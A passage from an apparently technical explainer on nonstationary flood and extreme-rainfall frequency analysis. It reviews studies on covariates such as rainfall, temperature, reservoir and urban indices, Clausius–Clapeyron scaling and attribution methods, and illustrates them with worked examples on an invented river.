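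Luke and colleagues also classified the rivers by summary measures of how the watershed worked, such as the runoff coefficient, which is the share of rainfall that becomes river flow. The trend model then performed markedly better. Paving a basin raises its runoff coefficient even in decades without a great flood, so a change in the coefficient is better evidence of the cause than a few large peaks near the end of a record. This result is consistent with Serinaldi and Kilsby's advice to look for a mechanism before fitting a trend.

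### Later comparisons

Rainfall can also enter the model as a covariate. In *Using climate information as covariates to improve nonstationary flood frequency analysis*, Anzolin, Chaffe, Vrugt and colleagues (2023) tested five covariates with the GEV distribution on 379 Brazilian flood records: annual temperature, El Niño, annual rainfall, the year's maximum rainfall and the year's maximum soil moisture. The two rainfall covariates gave better predictions outside the fitting period than the other three.

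A non-stationary model was preferable when floods were significantly correlated with the covariate in both the fitting period and the full record. This condition is hard to use in advance because the full record includes the years to be predicted, so an engineer has to assume that the correlation observed so far will last. The five covariates did not include time, so their ranking does not show that rainfall is a better covariate than time. A covariate model also needs future values of its covariate, which are much harder to know for rainfall than for time.

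Pooling sites may matter more than the choice of covariate. *Bayesian Spatiotemporal Nonstationary Model Quantifies Robust Increases in Daily Extreme Rainfall* (2025) compared three models of extreme rainfall on the western Gulf Coast. Two pooled data across stations, one stationary and one non-stationary, and the third was a non-stationary model fitted to each station separately. In cross-validation, the two pooled models performed about equally well, and the pooled non-stationary model was notably better than the station-by-station one. The pooled stationary model was the most accurate of the three for the 90th percentile of rainfall.

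One measure was the logarithmic score, which is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probability densities that a model gave to the observed values. Lower is better, and cutting the density of one observation to a tenth adds 2.3 to the total. The single-station model could give an extremely low density to some rainfall that occurred, which increased its score sharply. A trend estimated from one short record can produce such overconfidence, and data from neighbouring stations reduce it. The pooled models nearly tied, which suggests that most of the improvement in prediction came from pooling rather than from the covariate.

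*Single Shift Segmentation Improves Moderate Flood Estimates under Nonstationary Conditions* (Berton and Rahmani, 2025) uses an approach closer to the updated stationary model. Berton and Rahmani applied the Pettitt test to 84 US gauges with more than 100 years of data and, where it found a shift, fitted separate stationary distributions before and after it. The later segment gave the highest flood estimates at most of the 18 minimally disturbed sites, while the earlier segment did at several of the 66 others. They concluded that choosing the right segment gives more reliable estimates, but only for floods with return periods of up to 25 years.

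That limit makes sense, because splitting a record discards data. Using half of a hundred-year record from the invented river raises the standard error of the 25-year flood from 30 to 42 m³/s, and that of the 100-year flood from 40 to 57. The same shift in location therefore has to offset a larger loss of precision when the flood is rarer. Berton and Rahmani also compared fits to different parts of the record, which is weaker evidence about future floods than a split-sample test.

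These results suggest that physical information is more useful than the date, but the evidence is mostly indirect. The runoff coefficient helped to identify rivers where a trend was worth extending, and rainfall did better than other climate covariates in Brazil. Neither finding comes from a direct comparison of a physical covariate with time on the same floods withheld from fitting.

### Changes larger than any on record

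Held-out tests can only compare models under the changes that occurred during the record. Suppose the invented river's location parameter rises by 1 m³/s a year for fifty years and then by 3 m³/s a year for the next fifty. A split-sample test on the first fifty years would usually favour the stationary model, because the change between the two halves is small compared with the scatter. But that model would underestimate the average peak over the next fifty years by 101 m³/s, the updated model by 77 and the extended trend by 51. This reverses the test's usual ranking, and even the extended trend misses much of the change.

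The success of stationary models in US records is therefore partly evidence that past changes were modest or hard to estimate. Adding more gauges does not fully solve this, because many of the 1,250 records cover overlapping decades and so share much of the same climate history. Slater and colleagues also caution that a thirty-year shift may be only temporary when seen in a century-long record, so a model can score well or badly on the second half of a record for reasons that will not persist.

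The tests are weaker still for the floods that matter most to designers. A fifty-year test period has about a 60 percent chance of containing no 100-year flood, even if the model is exactly right. Ordinary floods then determine most of the score. Pooling a thousand such periods would include about 500 of these floods and could reveal whether models generally underestimate them, but it would not show which model is right for a particular river.

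Simulation avoids some of these problems because the analyst knows the true distribution. *Simulation experiments comparing nonstationary design-flood adjustments based on observed annual peak flows* (2022) used synthetic records to compare five methods of updating 10- and 100-year floods. Serinaldi, Lombardo and Kilsby (2025), in *Non-asymptotic distributions of water extremes*, argue more generally for checks of this sort, because a flawed method can give consistent but wrong answers on real data. But the 2022 experiments took their patterns of change from observed US floods. To test a larger change, the analyst has to decide what it might look like, which can't be determined from past peaks alone.

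## Warming as a covariate for extreme rainfall

Past peaks alone cannot show the effects of a change larger than any on record, but physics can sometimes help estimate them, most clearly for extreme rainfall. Warmer air can hold more water vapour, and the rate of increase follows from thermodynamics. This gives modellers a reason to use temperature instead of the date as the covariate, and a rough value for its effect before they look at any rainfall data.

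### How much more vapour warm air can hold

Water in a closed container evaporates until the vapour reaches a pressure at which evaporation and condensation balance. This saturation vapour pressure, e_s, depends only on temperature. At the balance point, a kilogram of liquid and a kilogram of vapour have the same Gibbs energy, a thermodynamic quantity that must be equal in both if neither is to grow at the other's expense. If the temperature rises by dT and the pressure by de_s, and the balance holds, both Gibbs energies must change by the same amount:

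−s_l dT + v_l de_s = −s_v dT + v_v de_s.

Here s is entropy and v is volume, both per kilogram, and the subscripts stand for liquid and vapour. Evaporating a kilogram of water takes the latent heat, L, and raises its entropy by L/T, so

de_s/dT = L/[T(v_v − v_l)].

A kilogram of liquid water fills one litre. At 15 °C a kilogram of saturated vapour fills nearly 80,000 litres, so the liquid's volume hardly matters. The ideal gas law gives v_v = R_v T/e_s, where R_v is the gas constant for water vapour. Substituting this and dividing by e_s gives the Clausius–Clapeyron rate:

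(1/e_s)(de_s/dT) = L/(R_v T²).

With L at 2.5 million joules per kilogram, R_v at 461.5 joules per kilogram per kelvin and T in kelvins, the rate is 7.3 percent per degree at 0 °C and 6.5 percent at 15 °C. Da Silva and Haerter (2025), in *Super-Clausius–Clapeyron scaling of extreme precipitation*, used an empirical formula instead:

e_s = 610.94 exp[17.625T/(243.04 + T)],

with T in degrees Celsius and e_s in pascals. Its slope is 7.3 percent per degree at 0 °C and 6.4 percent at 15 °C, which agrees well. The increases compound, so warming from 15 to 18 °C raises the saturation vapour pressure by 21 percent.

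### From vapour to rain

Rain forms when moist air rises, cools and loses its vapour. A rough formula for the rate is

rain rate ∝ efficiency × updraught speed × relative humidity × saturation humidity,

where efficiency is the share of the rising vapour that reaches the ground as rain. Small percentage changes in the four factors add up, and the Clausius–Clapeyron rate applies only to the last. Rainfall therefore increases by 7 percent per degree only if the other three stay the same. A drop in relative humidity from 80 to 78 percent would take away 2.5 points, while updraughts that strengthened by 7 percent per degree would double the rate. The heaviest rain must also keep coming from the same kinds of storm, at temperatures that rise as much as the covariate does.

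Climate models do not fully support these assumptions. *The physical basis for increases in precipitation extremes* reports that in simulations of the twenty-first century, extremes outside the tropics consistently increased more slowly than water vapour. In the tropics, the results differed between models. The increase is slower partly because condensation releases more heat in warmer air, so rising air cools less and a smaller share of its vapour condenses. Changes in updraughts and in the temperature at which the heaviest rain falls also affect the rate of increase.

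### Yearly maxima and global temperature

Westra, Alexander and Zwiers (2013), in *Global Increasing Trends in Annual Maximum Daily Precipitation*, tested the relationship between warming and rainfall on the wettest day of each year at 8,326 stations. Each station had more than 30 years of data between 1900 and 2009, with a median of 53 years. At every station they fitted a GEV distribution whose location parameter changed linearly with global average near-surface temperature. They chose global temperature partly because it is a proxy for the total moisture available to storms. The temperature at the gauge on the day of a storm gives little information about the region where the moisture came from.

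Extreme rainfall had a significant positive association with temperature at 10.0 percent of stations and a significant negative one at 2.2 percent. Chance alone should produce about 2.5 percent of each. Because neighbouring stations share storms, Westra and colleagues also made 1,000 artificial data sets by drawing whole years at random. This broke the link with temperature but kept the links between stations. None of the artificial data sets had nearly as many significant positive associations as the real data.

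The median increase in extreme rainfall was 7.7 percent per degree of global warming. It was 6.5 percent at stations with more than 70 years of data, 5.9 percent for 1900–1959 and 7.2 percent for 1960–2009. Giving less weight to densely gauged regions gave a median of 7.0 percent. All of these are close to the Clausius–Clapeyron rate, which was not built into any of the fits.

Yet 35 percent of stations had a negative estimate, which sampling error could produce even if extreme rainfall increased at all of them. Suppose that rainfall on the wettest day of the year at a hypothetical gauge follows a Gumbel distribution with location 60 mm and scale 15 mm, and that all its quantiles rise by 7 percent per degree of warming. If the world warms steadily by 0.6 °C over a 53-year record, the estimated effect of warming has a standard error of about 20 percentage points per degree, so the estimate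 would be positive only about 63 percent of the time. If every station were like this one, about 37 percent would have negative estimates.

The same noise makes a single gauge almost useless for estimating the rate. Reducing the standard error to 2 percentage points would take about 100 independent gauges, and more if the gauges record the same storms. The global median is strong evidence that the typical rate is near 7 percent, but it cannot confirm that rate for any one town.

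### Heavier rain on warmer days

*Increase in hourly precipitation extremes beyond expectations from temperature changes* (Lenderink and van Meijgaard, 2008) compared hourly rainfall on warm and cool days at De Bilt in the Netherlands. Above a daily average temperature of about 12 °C, the hourly extremes increased by roughly 14 percent per degree, about twice the Clausius–Clapeyron rate.

Later studies often used the dew point, the temperature to which air must cool before its vapour condenses. Dew point measures moisture directly, whereas air temperature may be high on days too dry for heavy rain. *Consistent large-scale response of hourly extreme precipitation to temperature variation* used dew point to analyse records from more than 7,000 hourly rain gauges worldwide. At more than 60 percent of the gauges, extreme rainfall increased with dew point at between one and two times the Clausius–Clapeyron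 rate, but the rates for whole regions were mostly close to Clausius–Clapeyron, with higher values in Europe.

The steeper rate had two main explanations. Condensation releases heat, which may strengthen a storm's updraughts and draw in more moisture. Alternatively, the type of rain may change with temperature. Cool days mostly bring stratiform rain, which is steady and widespread, while warm days bring more convective rain, which falls in short, intense bursts from thunderstorms. A comparison of warm and cool days would then partly measure the difference between the two types of rain.

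Da Silva and Haerter tested these explanations with ten-minute data from 514 German stations for 2005–2020. They classed rain as convective if lightning struck within 5 km of the station during the same ten minutes, and as stratiform if no lightning struck within 300 km during a three-hour window. For each type, they grouped the wet intervals by the dew point before each interval and took the 99th percentile of rainfall in each group.

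Extremes of both rain types increased with temperature at close to the Clausius–Clapeyron rate, but convective extremes were about eight times as intense. Combined extremes increased at nearly twice that rate because the convective share grew by about 41 percent per degree between 7 and 22 °C. If thunderstorms make up only 0.5 percent of wet intervals, the wettest 1 percent must include ordinary rain, but if they make up 10 percent, it can consist almost entirely of thunderstorms.

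The experiment also explains why earlier researchers found a steep rate even for convective rain. When Da Silva and Haerter widened the lightning radius from 5 to 300 km, which let in more stratiform rain, the rate for "convective" extremes rose from about 0.9 to 1.5 times the Clausius–Clapeyron rate.

University of Potsdam's *Extreme rainfall* (2025) may be premature in suggesting that the controversy "may now finally be settled". Its strict definitions left about half of the rain events unclassified, although rainfall in these events also increased at close to the Clausius–Clapeyron rate. Lightning requires strong updraughts, so selecting storms with lightning may hide some of the strengthening the test was meant to find. But lightning requires only a minimum strength, and if warmth greatly strengthened the storms above that minimum, their rainfall should still have increased faster than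 it did.

The steeper rate matters for flash floods even if it comes only from a mixture. Large clusters of thunderstorms contain both types of rain, and Da Silva and Haerter found that the clusters' extremes increased faster than the Clausius–Clapeyron rate as the convective share grew. The same was true of storms lasting 15 to 60 minutes.

### Why warm days are a poor guide to a warmer climate

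The De Bilt result describes how rainfall differs between cool and warm days in one climate. Warm days also differ from cool ones in season, wind direction and type of storm. Long-term warming raises temperatures in all seasons but does not replace winter weather patterns with summer ones. Rain also cools the air, so the temperature during a storm is partly a result of the rain.

Lenderink and colleagues (2011) favoured the explanation based on latent heat, but accepted that if the steep rate was a statistical effect, it was unlikely to predict changes in a warming climate well. Da Silva and Haerter's results suggest that the rate is a statistical effect. Warming could still increase the share of rain that comes from thunderstorms, but the German data do not imply that this share would grow by 41 percent for each degree of global warming.

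Recent German records support the same conclusion. Haerter, Hollstein and Da Silva (2026), in *Do short-duration precipitation extremes follow observed temperature trends*, found that short, intense rainfall had increased only modestly or not detectably over 30 years of marked warming. Temperatures in the dry periods just before rain had risen much less than the overall average. Rain seems to need moderate temperatures, so a hotter summer may bring more hot dry days without making the rainy ones much warmer. This is a conference abstract covering a short period, and natural variability could hide a moderate increase. But it identifies an unstated assumption behind day-to-day scaling, that storms warm as fast as the climate.

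In *Linking changes in hourly precipitation extremes to the Clausius-Clapeyron relation*, which used the regional climate model of KNMI, the Dutch weather service, hourly extremes increased by 10 to 20 percent per degree in large parts of central Europe, and daily extremes increased less. The model's grid cells were 25 km wide, too large to represent individual thunderstorms. Newer models have cells small enough to simulate them, but *Are dependencies of extreme rainfall on humidity more reliable* (Lenderink, Ban and colleagues, 2024) still described the influence of changes in relative humidity as uncertain. The evidence for increases well above 7 percent per degree is therefore stronger for short storms in some regions than for daily rain, and it does not support a general rule of 14 percent.

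Rates also depend on whether the analyst uses global or local warming. Land is warming faster than the global average. In a region that warms by 1.5 °C for each degree of global warming, an increase of 7 percent per global degree is about 4.6 percent per local degree. An engineer who applied 7 percent per degree to the local warming would overestimate the increase.

### Rainfall in event attribution

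After a damaging storm, attribution researchers estimate how much climate change has altered the odds of one at least as severe. Philip, Kew and colleagues (2020), in *A protocol for probabilistic extreme event attribution analyses*, describe the method of World Weather Attribution, a group that often publishes such estimates within weeks. For extreme rainfall, they assume that the location and scale grow in proportion and that the shape stays constant. Written as a GEV model, this is

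μ(T) = μ₀ exp(bT), σ(T) = σ₀ exp(bT), with ξ constant,

where T is the smoothed global mean temperature relative to a base period. The Clausius–Clapeyron relation inspired the exponential form, but the analyst estimates b from the data. An increase of 7 percent per degree corresponds to b = 0.068.

Under this model, warming multiplies every quantile by the same factor, exp(bT). The analyst computes the probability of the observed rainfall at today's temperature (p₁) and at the late nineteenth-century temperature (p₀). The probability ratio is p₁/p₀.

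At the invented gauge, the 100-year daily rainfall is 60 + 4.60 × 15, or 129 mm. After one degree of warming at 7 percent, the location is 64.2 mm and the scale 16.05 mm. An amount of 129 mm is now (129 − 64.2)/16.05, or 4.04, scale units above the location. The probability of exceeding it is

1 − exp[−exp(−4.04)] = 0.0175,

which makes it a 57-year event with a probability ratio of 1.75. The table gives the result for other rates.

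| Increase in all quantiles | New return period of 129 mm (years) | New 100-year rainfall (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 129 |
| 3% | 78 | 133 |
| 7% | 57 | 138 |
| 14% | 35 | 147 |

The dispute over steeper scaling has practical consequences, since doubling the rate cuts the return period from 57 to 35 years. An analyst who is right about how much heavier storms have become can still misjudge how much more often they occur, because that also depends on the form of the model and the weight of the tail. If only the location rose by 7 percent, 129 mm would become a 76-year event, because the distance from the location to the tail would not grow. If the gauge had a heavier tail, with a shape of 0.2, the same 7 percent would change the odds less, making the old 100-year rainfall a 73-year event.

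Philip and colleagues usually leave the storm that prompted the study out of the fit. They chose the place because of that storm, so including it would exaggerate the trend. As further safeguards, they pool data from stations with similar enough climates, repeat the fit on about 1,000 resampled data sets to estimate the uncertainty, and compare the results with climate models.

Their main assumption is that global warming caused most of the change in the distribution. Like carbon dioxide in Hirsch and Ryberg's study, global temperature has risen so steadily that its estimated effect may include the effects of other changes. Philip and colleagues warn in particular about air pollution, irrigation and changes in the roughness of the land surface. For the same reason, a model based on temperature and one based on the date may fit recent records equally well but differ when extended beyond them.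 If the world stopped warming, the odds in the temperature model would level off, while those in the date model would keep changing.

### Circulation and local departures

Thermodynamics gives good reason to expect heavier extreme rainfall in most places, with daily amounts rising by around 7 percent per degree of warming, but it does not determine where storms will go. Westra and colleagues found the largest increases near the equator and in high northern latitudes, and no significant change around 13°S and 11°N. Water vapour alone would not produce this pattern, and they suggested that changes in atmospheric circulation may contribute. The equatorial estimate is uncertain because one band near the equator had only 59 stations.

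Where storm tracks are moving away from a region, fewer storms could offset the extra moisture in each. *Thermodynamic Versus Large-Scale Controls on Extreme Precipitation* (Andria, Borga and Marani, 2025) criticizes Clausius–Clapeyron scaling for neglecting factors other than local temperature. A modeller can add a circulation index as a second covariate, as Coles did for the Fremantle sea levels, but then needs to know how that index will change.

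How storm size is changing is another open question, and it matters more to regional planners than to the designer of a single culvert. Environmental News Network's *The Changing Shape of Extreme Rain in the U.S* (2026) describes a study which found that the average station in the eastern United States has recorded more days of extreme rain since 1980, even though the number of extreme events may have fallen. This is possible if each event covers a larger area. In Europe, *More intense and more dispersed convective cell clusters in European MCSs* (Da Silva and Haerter, 2026) attributes about 80 percent of the increase in rainfall averaged over areas 10 to 100 km across to heavier rain at each point. Increases in the size and the number of storm cell clusters each contributed about 20 percent, and wider spacing between clusters offset about 20 percent. A model fitted to one gauge cannot separate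 these effects, which help determine how much water reaches a river. Soil and snow can also keep changes in floods from matching changes in rainfall.

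## Physical covariates for river floods

A storm that breaks a rainfall record does not always cause a record flood. In *If Precipitation Extremes Are Increasing, Why Aren’t Floods?*, Sharma, Wasko and Lettenmaier (2018) cite a comparison of the heaviest 1 percent of rainfall events with the highest 1 percent of river flows across the contiguous United States. Extreme rain led to extreme flow only 36 percent of the time. The figure was 62 percent when soil moisture beforehand was above its median and 13 percent when it was below.

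These figures imply that about 47 percent of the storms fell on wet soil. If a drier climate cut that share to 37 percent and nothing else changed, extreme storms would cause about 14 percent fewer extreme flows. A model that links floods to warming therefore has to include what happens to rain after it lands, as well as the increase in rainfall.

### Why floods and rainfall diverge

Higher temperatures dry the soil between storms, so the ground absorbs more rain from the next one. They also shrink the snowpack and melt it earlier, which tends to reduce snowmelt floods. Short, intense storms may be covering smaller areas. This would reduce the flow from large catchments but matter little in small ones, which a single storm can soak entirely. Sharma and colleagues treat cities as an exception because paved ground stores little water, so floods there follow rainfall closely.

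The rarity of the flood also matters. Once the soil is full, most further rain runs off, so the biggest floods depend less on how dry the ground was beforehand. Sharma and colleagues therefore expected the rarest floods to grow while ordinary ones shrank, particularly on large rivers. Their evidence that the rarest floods would grow is thin, because it comes partly from the tentative 2002 search by Milly's team. If they are right, water supply could also suffer, because ordinary floods refill reservoirs, while much of a very large flood spills over the dam.

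### Dams and cities

Spain had 58 large dams in 1900 and 1,195 in 2000. López and Francés (2013), in *Non-stationary flood frequency analysis in continental Spanish rivers*, analysed yearly flood peaks from 1950 to 2007 at 20 gauges, 12 of them downstream of reservoirs. They measured the dams' influence with a reservoir index:

RI = Σ (A_i/A_T)(C_i/C_T).

Here A_i is the area that drains into reservoir i, and C_i is the reservoir's capacity. A_T is the whole area upstream of the gauge, and C_T is the river's mean yearly runoff there. A reservoir that collects water from half of that area and can hold 60 percent of the mean yearly runoff adds 0.3 to the index.

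The reservoir index improved the model only at the six gauges where it exceeded 0.25, a threshold López and Francés took from related work. The lowest value among those six was 0.276 and the highest elsewhere was 0.129, so it is impossible to tell from these rivers where between the two the effect begins. At several of the six, floods fell abruptly in the 1960s and 1970s, and a model with time as its only covariate reproduced the drop poorly. But the index counts a reservoir's total capacity, not the space free when a flood arrives, so a reservoir scores the same whether managers keep it full for irrigation or empty to catch floods.

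For cities, the usual covariate is the share of the basin that is built up, or population as a substitute. Faulkner, Longfield and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling non-stationary flood frequency in England and Wales using physical covariates*, point out that urban area normally only grows and that planners can predict it reasonably well under a range of scenarios. Suppose the invented river's location rises by 2 m³/s for each percentage point of the basin that is built up, and that this share grew from 10 to 35 percent over the fifty-year record. The location then rose from 300 to 350 m³/s, the same rise as a trend of 1 m³/s a year would give. If the built-up share can grow only to 40 percent, the urban model gives a 100-year flood of 820 m³/s in another fifty years, while the time trend gives 860 m³/s.

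### Climate patterns and rainfall

López and Francés also used four indices of winter air-pressure patterns, including the North Atlantic Oscillation, which influences how many Atlantic storms reach Spain. The indices overlap, so they combined them into two components that explained 93 percent of their variance. The first component affected the typical flood at 18 of the 20 gauges.

López and Francés tested prediction by refitting the models to data from 1950–1990 at two gauges and comparing them with the floods of 1991–2007. The time trend kept falling and underestimated the later floods, while the model with climate and reservoir indices did better. This tested only the relationship between the indices and floods, since an engineer in 1990 would not have known the later index values. They acknowledged that nobody had long-term predictions for all four indices.

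Faulkner and colleagues made a larger comparison, using 375 gauges in England and Wales with a median record of 48 years. Their physical covariates were annual, autumn and winter rainfall and two Atlantic pressure patterns. Each model could include one of these, time, both or neither. They first removed the linear trend from each physical covariate, so that only time could account for a steady change in floods.

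The best model by BIC included a physical covariate at 97 percent of gauges. It also included time at 36 percent, while time alone was best at 1 percent. Annual rainfall was the most common covariate, affecting the location parameter at 65 percent of gauges. Winter rainfall did best at many gauges on chalk, where floods depend on how far winter rain has raised the water table.

The result is of limited use for long-term prediction. Where the best model included both time and a physical covariate, Faulkner and colleagues tried replacing them with the physical covariate alone, with its trend restored. The fit got worse at most of these gauges. Rainfall therefore explains much of the year-to-year variation in flood size, but often not why floods have grown over decades. Annual rainfall also includes rain from the storm that caused the flood and rain that fell afterwards.

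### Software and recent comparisons

In *A generalized framework for process-informed nonstationary extreme value analysis*, Ragno, AghaKouchak and colleagues (2019) introduced ProNEVA, free software that accepts any covariate the analyst supplies. It fits the GEV, generalized Pareto and log-Pearson Type III distributions by Bayesian inference. The location parameter can be a linear, quadratic or exponential function of the covariate, but the shape parameter can only be a linear one. Their examples include flood peaks that depend on urban growth and temperatures that depend on carbon dioxide emissions. They call the method "process-informed", but the physics enters only through the analyst's choice of covariate and any limits the analyst sets on extrapolation, so the software would also fit a model with a meaningless covariate.

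A model with a good statistical score can still give absurd results. Yeğin, Karakaya and Kentel Erdoğan (2025), in *Nonstationary Frequency Analysis of Annual Maximum Flow Series*, compared six distributions and seven covariates for the Silifke region of Turkey. The GEV had the best AIC, but its best model gave a 500-year flood nearly 19 standard deviations away from the largest flow on record. They chose the Gumbel distribution instead, which fixes the shape parameter at zero. This removed the absurd estimate, but the new one could be too low if the river's flows have a heavy tail.

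Covariates for land use, including a satellite measure of vegetation, had a stronger influence than those for climate, and the reservoir index was the most representative. Time was one of the seven covariates, so the index was apparently more than a proxy for time. But one region is not enough evidence that dams and land use generally matter more than climate.

*Regional Analysis of the Dependence of Peak-Flow Quantiles on Climate* (Over and colleagues, 2025) pooled 330 gauged basins in the US Midwest, excluding regulated and urban basins to isolate the effect of climate. The study ran each basin's weather through a simple model of snow, soil moisture and evaporation. The highest daily flow simulated each year predicted flood peaks better than rainfall did, which makes sense because the simulated flow accounts for dry soil and melting snow. The effect of climate also varied steadily between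 common and rare floods, so adjusting every flood by the same percentage would be wrong.

Over and colleagues used the relationship to update flood estimates to the climate of 2018, so they did not need to project future climate. When they treated each basin as if it had no gauge, the errors roughly doubled. To project further ahead, an engineer would need to project extremes of daily weather. Faulkner and colleagues left extreme rainfall out of their study because using it would replace one extreme value problem with another.

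### Averaging over wet and dry years

At one gauge in the Duero basin, López and Francés estimated the flow with a 1 percent yearly chance of being exceeded at 1,899 m³/s in 1968 and 223 m³/s in 1988. Their stationary estimate was 989 m³/s. They took such swings as a sign that stationary designs can be too risky or too large. But the 1968 estimate is conditional on that winter's pressure pattern, and it would be the 100-year flood only if every winter had the same pattern. A dam or culvert has to last through many different winters, so neither extreme is a design flood.

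A designer needs the probability averaged over the covariate's own distribution. If F(y | x) is the chance that the year's peak stays below y when the covariate is x, and f(x) is the density of the covariate, the averaged distribution is

F(y) = ∫ F(y | x) f(x) dx.

Suppose a third of the invented river's years are dry, a third average and a third wet, and that rainfall changes only the location.

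| Kind of year | Location (m³/s) | 100-year flood (m³/s) | Yearly chance of exceeding 760 m³/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 200 | 660 | 0.4% |
| Average | 300 | 760 | 1.0% |
| Wet | 400 | 860 | 2.7% |
| All years, averaged | – | 791 | 1.4% |

An engineer gets 760 m³/s either by putting average rainfall into the model or by averaging the three conditional floods. That figure is too low because wet years produce about two-thirds of the floods above it. The engineer has to average the probabilities first and then find the flow.

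Faulkner and colleagues call the result an integrated flow estimate. To compute it, an analyst:

1. fits the model to the floods and covariates;
2. picks a trial flow and calculates the chance of staying below it under each observed set of covariate values;
3. averages those chances, optionally after smoothing the distribution of the covariates;
4. adjusts the trial flow until the average reaches the target, such as 99 percent.

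The covariate record can be longer than the flood record, and the extra years improve the estimate of how often wet years occur. If the model also includes time, the analyst can estimate the current hazard by fixing the date at the latest year and averaging only over the physical covariate.

The largest recorded flood on the Leven at Leven Bridge was 125 m³/s. The stationary model gave a 38 percent chance of a flood that large at least once in the 48-year record, and the averaged model gave just under 80 percent, though with much wider confidence limits. On a stationary river, a 100-year flood and a roughly 30-year flood would have these chances of occurring in 48 years. Across all the gauges, the median ratio of non-stationary to stationary estimates was close to 1, but for the 1 percent flood the ratio ranged from 0.54 to nearly 7.

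Analysts could also average over projected rainfall, but Faulkner and colleagues warn that this is valid only if the covariates fully explain the changes in floods. R-universe's *Regularized Point Processes and Stochastic Marginalization for Extremes* (2026) describes an R package that automates the averaging with simulated covariate series.

### Five tests for a covariate

JBA Trust's *Non stationarity and flooding workshop Report* (2018) advised that time is not necessarily the best explanation for changing floods, but urged care in using physical covariates for prediction. A covariate meant for design should pass five tests.

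1. **It has a mechanism.** A shared upward trend is not enough. The chalk rivers are more convincing, because the effect of winter rain appears where the geology predicts it.
2. **Its record is as long as the floods'.** Otherwise the analyst has to discard flood years or guess the missing values. Satellite measures of vegetation, for example, do not exist for the early decades of many gauges.
3. **It varies differently from the calendar.** If a covariate has a correlation of 0.95 with the date and the model includes both, the standard error of its coefficient more than triples. Fifty years of data then carry about as much information about its effect as five years would without the correlation.
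4. **The relationship holds outside the fitted range.** A line fitted to a basin that was 10 to 35 percent urban may be wrong at 70 percent.
5. **Someone can forecast it usefully.** The forecast's own error then becomes part of the flood estimate.

Annual rainfall does well on the first three criteria but is doubtful on the last two. Urban area has a clear mechanism and is easier to forecast, but it often increases almost steadily over time. The pressure indices vary independently of time but are hard to predict decades ahead.

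### When a reservoir fills

The fourth test is the hardest to check because the record may not show the point where a relationship stops holding. Suppose engineers build a reservoir on the invented river. It releases at most 400 m³/s and stores any inflow above that until it has stored 15 million cubic metres. After that, all the inflow passes over the spillway. In the table, each flood is assumed to rise steadily from zero for a day and fall back to zero over the next day.

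| Return period of inflow (years) | Peak inflow (m³/s) | Peak below the dam (m³/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 525 | 400 |
| 100 | 760 | 400 |
| 245 | 850 | 731 |
| 1,000 | 991 | 991 |

An inflow 12 percent larger than the 100-year flood of 760 m³/s raises the peak downstream by 83 percent, from 400 to 731 m³/s. There is about a 60 percent chance that no inflow will exceed 760 m³/s in fifty years, in which case the gauge below the dam will never record more than 400 m³/s. A model fitted to those peaks would capture the dam's usual effect but not the risk of a 731 m³/s flood. Including the reservoir index would not help, because it stays constant after construction. Real spillways make the jump less abrupt, but it is still safer to estimate the distribution of inflows and simulate how the reservoir changes them.

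### Floods of mixed origin

A flood record can also be misleading when its floods have different causes. In western Spain, major floods mostly come from winter fronts from the Atlantic, while the Mediterranean coast gets violent storms in late summer and early autumn. At one gauge in the Pyrenees, where snowmelt also causes floods, López and Francés's pressure indices described the peaks poorly.

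Consider a mountain river whose highest snowmelt flow each year follows a Gumbel distribution with location 300 m³/s and scale 40. Its highest rain flood has location 150 and scale 130. If the two are independent, the year's peak stays below x with probability

F(x) = F_snow(x) × F_rain(x).

Snowmelt causes the annual peak flow in about three years out of four, but nearly all the largest floods come from rain. The true 100-year flood is 748 m³/s. A single Gumbel distribution that matches the river's 2-year and 10-year floods gives about 630 m³/s instead, which has a true return period of about 40 years.

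Now suppose warming lowers the location parameter for snowmelt floods by 40 m³/s and makes every rain flood 10 percent larger. The median yearly peak falls from 332 to 306 m³/s, while the 100-year flood rises from 748 to 823 m³/s. A trend test on the yearly peaks would tend to show a decrease even as the 100-year flood grew. Sharma and colleagues expected this pattern, and a model that only shifts one distribution up or down cannot reproduce it.

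The remedy is to model each type of flood separately, with snowpack as the covariate for snowmelt floods and temperature or rainfall as the covariate for rain floods. Marra, Zoccatelli and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency analysis of hydro-meteorological extremes emerging from multiple nonstationary underlying processes*, proposed a framework in which the intensity and probability of each process can both change. But hydrologists then need to know the cause of every flood, and a list of yearly maxima omits many of the floods these models need. On the mountain river, it would omit the largest rain flood in three years out of four.

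## Forecasts that depend on a projected covariate

When a model uses a physical covariate instead of the date, forecasting extremes also requires forecasting the covariate. An engineer who models floods as a function of temperature and needs a design flow for 2075 can be wrong about both the temperature that year and its effect on floods.

### Errors in the slope and in the covariate

Suppose a river's location parameter changes by bC, where b is the fitted slope and C is the covariate's distance from its average over the record. If the errors in b and C are independent, the mean square of the product is the product of the mean squares. Subtracting the squared average leaves the variance:

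Var(bC) = [b² + Var(b)][C² + Var(C)] − b²C²

= b²Var(C) + C²Var(b) + Var(b)Var(C).

On the right-hand side, b and C are the central estimates. The term b²Var(C) comes from the forecast of the covariate. The term C²Var(b) comes from the slope and grows with the square of the distance from the fitted data. If the covariate is the date, Var(C) is zero and only C²Var(b) remains.

Suppose the invented river's location parameter rises by 50 m³/s per degree of regional warming, and the region warms steadily by 1 °C over the fifty-year record. This gives the same rise of 1 m³/s a year as before, and the standard error of the slope becomes 63 m³/s per degree. Suppose also that climate models project a temperature fifty years ahead of 2 °C above the record's average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. The table also shows a slope estimated from about 18 independent gauges, and a warmer future.

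| Standard error of slope (m³/s per °C) | Warming (°C) | b²Var(C) | C²Var(b) | Var(b)Var(C) | Total error in location (m³/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 2 ± 0.5 | 625 | 15,876 | 992 | 132 |
| 15 | 2 ± 0.5 | 625 | 900 | 56 | 40 |
| 15 | 4 ± 1 | 2,500 | 3,600 | 225 | 80 |

With a single gauge, a perfect temperature forecast would reduce the total error only from 132 to 126 m³/s, so better climate models help this engineer very little until more gauges are available to estimate the slope more precisely. The formula also assumes that the errors are independent. If the climate models that project the fastest warming also overestimate the response of rainfall, the errors reinforce each other.

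### From emissions to a flood estimate

Hydrologists often simulate the river's response instead of estimating b from the gauge. They start with an emissions scenario, an assumed path of greenhouse gases and other pollutants. A global climate model turns this into weather on a coarse grid, and a regional climate model or a statistical method adds local detail, a step called downscaling. Bias correction then adjusts the simulated weather to resemble past observations. A hydrological model converts the corrected rain and temperature into river flow, and the analyst fits an extreme value distribution to the simulated yearly peaks.

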